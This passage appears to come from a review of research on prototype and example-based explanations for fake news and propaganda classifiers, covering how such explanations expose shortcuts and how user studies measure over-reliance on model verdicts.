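Examples were more useful when the shortcut was a pattern. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions tended to have the same form. Highlighting single words in one question would not reveal this. To check whether the model relied on the form, they changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?". Every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did. This is encouraging for fake news, because a register is also a pattern. But when they inspected tweets that influenced a hate speech classifier, they noticed nothing odd, while word scores showed that the classifier was responding to punctuation marks.

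A computer may be better than a person at comparing the examples. Film reviews sometimes include a rating such as "8/10", and Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirmed that their model used these numbers. For each test review with a rating, they used a simple classifier to find the words that best separated the most similar training reviews from the least similar. A number was among the top five words for 99% of these test reviews, compared with 78% when they applied integrated gradients to the test review itself. The similar reviews contained the clue, but a program had to compare them with dissimilar ones to find it.

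Finding a feature in the examples doesn't prove that the model used it. Han and colleagues studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tends to answer yes when the two share many words. They tested it on pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The most influential training pairs tended to share many words too, as expected if the model was using the shortcut. But this tendency was almost as strong when the model answered no. The examples indicated that the model had picked up on the shared words, but not whether those words had determined its answer. Han and colleagues call a shortcut's presence in the influential examples necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

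#### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Auditors often don't know which spurious cue a model might have learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation, using image classifiers. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images so that the model learned to use it, and trained normal models for comparison. When the test image contained the planted cue, influence functions retrieved more training images with the same cue. When it didn't, they counted how many retrieved images came from the right class and found no measurable difference from a normal model.

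That count can be misleadingly reassuring. All the marked training images belong to one class, so a model that relies on the mark retrieves examples with the same label and appears consistent. Similarly, to support a "true" verdict, a detector trained on ISOT could retrieve five articles labelled "true" because all five came from Reuters.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When participants weren't warned about shortcuts, the median rating for both the normal model and the one with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with influential examples. The examples made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart. Warning them about possible shortcuts didn't help either, as both models again had a median of 3 with examples.

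*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task, argues more optimistically that some may detect shortcuts nobody suspected. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a partial success with a method that doesn't use examples as explanations. It added a line beginning "Site:", similar to a newswire tag, to the text given to a classifier of images and text. The method measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a verdict, and flags the verdict if the balance is unusual among 25 similar reference cases. It caught 73.8% of the verdicts based on a text shortcut, with no false alarms. But only a few of the 100 reference cases contained a shortcut, whereas nearly every true article in ISOT names the agency, so relying on the name would look normal there.

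### How to test a fake news detector

No one appears to have published a test of this kind for prototypes in fake news detection, but a researcher could take most of the design from existing experiments. The researcher could invent a news agency, add its tag to 95% of the true training articles and none of the fake ones, and train a detector. ISOT would be a poor corpus for this because style already separates its classes so well that the detector would gain little accuracy from learning the tag. Participants might then correctly name style as the shortcut instead of the tag. A collection in which each publisher has both true and false articles would be better.

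The next step is to confirm that the detector has learned the tag. Adapted to this case, the measure that Adebayo and colleagues use is

shortcut score = ("fake" verdicts that become "true" after adding the tag) / (untagged articles labelled "fake")

If adding the tag changes 460 out of 500 verdicts, the score is 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues require more than 0.85 for a model with a shortcut and less than 0.1 for a normal one. The researcher should also try a different agency's name, to check whether any agency name has the same effect. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a similar control, in which each of 1,000 film reviews is run once with the planted actor's name and once with a random actor's.

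Participants would then see prototypes, highlighted words, both, or random articles from the predicted class, and say what they think the detector relies on. Half of the submitted articles should lack the tag, because a real auditor may not pick one that has it. The random articles provide a baseline, since prototypes aren't worth using if people find the tag just as often from random articles.

The test also needs a detector that never receives the tag. The researcher could train it on untagged articles and restore the tag only when showing them to participants. Every "true" prototype would then carry a tag that had no effect on any verdict. If participants blamed the tag equally often for both detectors' verdicts, their explanations would reflect the articles they were shown rather than how the model works.

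A second round could plant a style, for example by rewriting the true training articles in the style of one publisher. Removing the agency's name from ISOT does not remove its style. Some of the software already exists. Quanda, a toolkit for evaluating methods that trace verdicts to training data, includes a measure of shortcut detection.

### What an auditor can learn from a whole class

Prototypes are more likely to expose a publisher when an auditor looks at all the prototypes for a class instead of only those shown for one verdict. Nkalashe's MMD-critic set contains 54 true ISOT articles. In their original form, nearly all of them would name Reuters, while the fake ones almost never would. Even an auditor focused on topics might well notice this by the third or fourth article, and could then ask where the rest of the true articles came from.

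For ISOT, however, a random sample would work just as well. The name appears in 99.2% of the true articles, so five chosen at random have a 96% chance of all containing it. Prototypes could be more useful if the true articles came from ten agencies, each with its own style. Five random articles would probably include no more than one from any particular agency, so its style would be hard to spot. A prototype for each agency, shown with a few of the articles it represents, would provide several examples of each style.

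The display should print the publisher's name next to each article and keep datelines, bylines and picture captions, which researchers often remove as noise. If the corpus records the publisher or subject, training a classifier on that field alone, as Verma did, is quicker. All of Verma's experiments with simple classifiers took about twelve minutes on an ordinary processor. Prototypes are better for finding features that nobody recorded, such as the "featured image" captions in the fake articles.

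Auditors who suspect that a detector relies on the publisher could remove the agency's name and rerun it, but if the verdict stays the same, the detector may still be responding to the agency's style. A better experiment uses articles whose accuracy doesn't match their publisher's usual record. Auditors could use articles that an outlet has retracted or corrected, which Verma suggests as material for new corpora. If the detector labels a retracted newswire report "true" and displays the same prototypes as it does for an accurate one, auditors have good reason to think that the prototypes represent the publisher.

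## Do prototype explanations help people judge the news and the model?

An editor who sees three scandal stories as prototypes beside a "fake" verdict may use them to judge the news story, the classifier, or both. Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx's prototypes help with either task, collecting 540 responses from crowd workers in the United States to 20 sentences. This appears to be the only published experiment in which people judged news text with the help of prototypes.

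### Spotting propaganda

ProtoTEx had labelled ten of the sentences correctly and ten wrongly, with propaganda and ordinary sentences equally common in both groups. Das and colleagues told participants that the model was wrong half the time, to keep them from trusting it too much. They also explained four propaganda techniques: appeal to authority, exaggeration or minimisation, loaded language and doubt. Participants then rated whether each sentence contained propaganda, from "definitely" to "definitely not", or said they had no idea.

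The study compared four displays: the sentence alone, the sentence with five random training sentences, the sentence with five training sentences representing the most influential prototypes, and the sentence with those same five and the model's prediction. Das and colleagues then resampled the responses to estimate the effect of a more or less accurate model. To simulate a model that is right 75% of the time, for example, they drew three-quarters of the responses from sentences that ProtoTEx had labelled correctly.

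| Display | Model accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | not shown | 59% |
| Random examples | not shown | 44% |
| Prototypes | 0% | 38% |
| Prototypes and verdict | 0% | 26% |
| Prototypes and verdict | 75% | 67% |
| Prototypes and verdict | 100% | 84% |

When the model was right half the time, people did best with the sentence alone, worse with prototypes added, and worst with random examples.

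The 75% row is closest to real use, because ProtoTEx's F1 scores imply that it labels about 79% of test sentences correctly. There, people's accuracy rose from 59% to 67%. They would have scored 75% by copying all the model's verdicts without reading the examples, so the prototypes didn't help them do better than the model.

However, participants never used a model that was right 75% or 100% of the time. They believed the model they used was wrong half the time. People who knew a model was usually right would probably follow it more often, and so do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

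The top and bottom scores, 84% and 26%, also come from different sets of ten sentences. The sentences that ProtoTEx got wrong may be harder for people too, which would account for part of the gap. Das and colleagues give only one unaided score for all 20 sentences, so the effect of the display can't be separated from the difficulty of the sentences. The result at 50% avoids this problem because it covers all 20. The average of 84% and 26% is 55%, four points below the score for the sentence alone. With so few sentences, the drop may be due to chance, but people did not score higher on average with the display.

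Oddly, random examples lowered accuracy by 15 points. Participants may have assumed that the examples were related to the sentence, or the extra reading may have made more of them give up. Das and colleagues correctly conclude that prototypes can improve performance compared with random examples, but an explanation can be better than random examples and still leave people worse off than they would be with no explanation.

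The experiment also had no display that showed the verdict without the prototypes. Participants who reached 84% may have read the verdict and skipped the prototypes.

### Persuasion or insight

An explanation that gives people insight should help them notice when the model is wrong, whereas one that merely persuades them will move them towards its verdict either way. Participants who saw ProtoTEx's verdict and prototypes could hardly tell when it was wrong. They agreed with it on 84% of the sentences it had labelled correctly and on up to 74% of those it had labelled wrongly. (The second figure is lower if some of them answered "no idea".)

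The study had five sentences for each combination of label and verdict, so a "propaganda" verdict was correct five times out of ten. Following a model can be sensible if it is usually right, but here participants who took the warning seriously would have ignored the verdicts.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) use "over-reliance" to mean accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The verdict alone could have caused over-reliance in the ProtoTEx study, but the prototypes seem to have contributed. When participants saw prototypes for a wrong verdict without the verdict itself, they scored 38%, compared with 59% unaided, though harder sentences may explain some of the difference.

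Prototypes can easily persuade readers to accept a wrong verdict, because ProtoTEx retrieves five training sentences for every verdict and shows them in the same kind of display whether the verdict is right or wrong. If an accurate version of the senator story were mislabelled as "fake", it would still appear beside three similar scandals.

A drop in accuracy at spotting propaganda doesn't prove that the prototypes taught people nothing about ProtoTEx. Das and colleagues tested that separately.

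### Predicting ProtoTEx's verdicts

In this test of simulatability, participants saw a sentence with five examples and predicted the model's verdict on the same rating scale. They were correct 50% of the time with prototypes and 43.3% with random examples. Even if all 540 responses had come from this comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

Excluding the "no idea" responses also removes the gap. These made up 23.3% of responses with random examples and 8% with prototypes. Among the remaining responses, about 56% were correct with random examples and 54% with prototypes. Prototypes made people more willing to predict the verdict, but no more accurate when they did.

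Das and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 40%, because two of the five options on the scale correspond to each verdict. But a participant who ignored the "no idea" option and chose between the two verdicts at random would score 50% on average, the same as participants who had studied the prototypes.

Participants predicted 57% of ProtoTEx's correct verdicts and 43% of its wrong ones. People who ignored the examples and judged the sentences themselves would produce almost the same pattern. Unaided participants were right about propaganda 59% of the time. If they had used those judgements to predict ProtoTEx's verdicts, they would have matched about 59% of the correct verdicts and 41% of the wrong ones, assuming both groups of sentences were equally hard.

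The choice of examples may have made the task harder. In its standard form, ProtoTEx has only one prototype for ordinary sentences, so at least four of the five examples must have represented propaganda prototypes, even when the verdict was "not propaganda". Someone who took them to mean the verdict was "propaganda" would have been right for ten of the 20 sentences. A fake news version with a single prototype for "true" would have the same problem, because its explanations of "true" verdicts would show mostly fake articles.

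### Predicting verdicts on other texts

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a more careful test of simulatability on film reviews and on census records that a model used to predict income. They collected 2,166 responses in 39 sessions with students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the five explanations came from a prototype network. It showed the prototype most similar to the input and highlighted up to six words that had made the input resemble it.

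Each student made predictions before and after seeing explanations, which makes it possible to measure what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts, so students couldn't succeed by working out the right label. They used two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, then predicted the model's verdicts on new ones. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and made the predictions again.
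- In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and its verdict, then predicted whether the verdict would change after a program had altered some of the words or values. They repeated the task with an explanation of the original verdict.

Prototypes raised students' accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 18). In the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from the examples.

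In one counterfactual item, the original review said that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model labelled it positive. The prototype was another review that criticised a film and then partly excused it, and the highlighted words were "but" and "funny". The altered review kept both words, so a student could infer that the label would stay the same. In another item, the network displayed a prototype but no highlighted words. Hase and Bansal comment that this left it unclear why the prototype was similar or what would change the label.

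This is the best evidence that prototypes can give people some insight into a text classifier, but it isn't strong. The 9.5-point gain combines results from film reviews and census records. For film reviews alone, with both tests combined, the gain was 3.7 points and could easily be chance. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons, ten by type of test and ten by type of data. Two looked significant, but about one would be expected to by chance alone.

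The students' opinions of the explanations did not reliably predict which ones helped them. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reason for a verdict. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of anywhere from a 2.9-point fall to a 5.2-point rise. Asking newsroom staff whether they like prototypes would therefore reveal little about whether the prototypes help.

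Xie and colleagues report much higher scores for their network, proto-lm. Three crowd workers predicted the network's output on 50 examples from each of two tasks, using either the five most similar prototypes or another explanation. The table shows how often the workers were right. Guided backprop, like integrated gradients, scores individual words.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Answers a question |
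|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

Three people are too few to rank these methods. On film reviews, prototypes beat LIME by only about four answers out of 150. The models were also about 97% and 95% accurate, so a worker who judged every film review correctly would have predicted the model's answer about 97% of the time without learning anything about the model. Xie and colleagues chose accurate models because Das and colleagues had found that prototypes were less useful when the model was wrong, but this left almost no model errors in the study, and those are the cases in which people most need an explanation.

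The 42.3% score for random examples is again strange, because anyone who can read a film review should be able to guess a 97% accurate verdict more often than that. The workers evidently let the examples override their own reading, so prototypes that support a mistake could mislead them. Xie and colleagues also saw this problem on a small scale when they displayed the model's verdict beside the prototypes. The workers became slightly less accurate about the true labels, which the researchers attribute to copying the model's mistakes.

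### Similar examples in fact-checking and memes

For a bachelor's thesis, *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*, Singh (2023) interviewed 20 students at Delft University of Technology about a fact-checking model that compares claims with Wikipedia, and about explanations of its verdicts. One type of explanation showed the nearest training examples, which are neighbours and not prototypes, with a score for how much each influenced the verdict. Another highlighted the parts of the Wikipedia text that the model had used.

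On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the neighbours 2.3 or 2.4 for being convincing, depending on the layout, and about the same for usefulness. They rated the highlighted text 4.6 for being convincing and 3.8 for usefulness. Half of the students said they understood why the system had selected the neighbours but saw no connection between them and the claim. Their reaction is reasonable, since the highlighted passage might show who owns the company in the claim, but an article about another company can't.

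Singh measured opinions rather than accuracy, and showed the explanations in a fixed order, which may have affected the ratings. Low ratings may even be desirable if they mean that irrelevant examples don't persuade people, although participants in the ProtoTEx study were also free to dismiss the examples and their judgements still shifted.

Thakur and colleagues didn't test the meme classifiers described in the first section on users. They inspected the retrieved memes themselves and found the post-hoc examples more intuitive than the prototypes. The prototype model had kept as many prototypes as there were training memes, so it hadn't summarised the classes. The text-only version of the post-hoc system correctly labelled a meme about women and kitchens as misogynous, but none of the memes it retrieved were about that subject. A user who judged the label by those examples might have rejected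 it, so examples can also make people trust a model too little.

### Over-reliance on other explanations

The studies below tested explanations other than prototypes for misinformation verdicts. They had larger samples than the ProtoTEx experiments, and some included comparisons that those experiments lacked.

In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) included a group that saw an AI assistant's verdicts without explanations. They analysed data from 201 crowd workers, who chose 12 stories to share from a queue in which half were fake. The assistant was right 75% of the time, and its explanations included highlighted words and scores for related articles. Without the assistant, 68.4% of the stories people shared were true, compared with 75.1% when the assistant gave every type of explanation. The explanations did not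 significantly improve on the verdict alone. This makes it more likely that much of the benefit in the ProtoTEx study also came from the verdict.

None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the assistant's verdicts either. Scores ranged from 54.7% with highlighted words to 62.2% with all the explanations together. One participant reported feeling sure of how the assistant worked, but then predicting only about one in four of its verdicts correctly.

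Highlighted words did make people more sceptical. Agreement with the assistant was 51%, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and many participants commented that it seemed to look for keywords. Mohseni and colleagues see this as a way to prevent overtrust. However, they counted agreement only when people had opened the verdict, so some of the gap may come from people who stopped opening it. A general loss of trust also doesn't show that people could spot the assistant's mistakes, since it was still right three times out of four.

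Other experiments found that explanations influenced people without reliably making them more accurate. In Lim's (2023) *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, explanations made little difference to how much 180 participants agreed with an automated fact-checker. Their judgements did become more alike, which Lim takes as a sign that they relied on the explanations. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, summarises a study in which highlighted features and written explanations both made a fact-checking system seem more useful. Neither consistently improved accuracy, and explanations sometimes made people overconfident.

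Explanations were more successful in two experiments reported in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Crowd workers judged claims about COVID-19 and politics with explanations based on a claim's wording, its social context (such as who had shared it), or both. They judged more accurately when the two explanations agreed. In the COVID-19 experiment, they did no better with conflicting explanations than with none. Some examined the claim more critically, while others relied on what they already believed. A prototype display that included examples from both classes might therefore not help readers judge the news.

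Warren and colleagues tested whether people could reject wrong verdicts when they had evidence to check. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims with a language model's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents it had used. Participants could accept the verdict or decide the claim needed more research. They accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a much larger difference than in the ProtoTEx study. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since asking for more research is easier than contradicting a model.

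Written explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't prove that the documents helped people reject wrong verdicts.

Some participants also seem to have relied on the explanations instead of checking the evidence themselves. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Prototypes might have the same effect, and they would be a worse substitute for checking, because the written explanations at least quoted or summarised the evidence. A reader of the senator story who stopped after reading about three similar scandals would not see the bank records.
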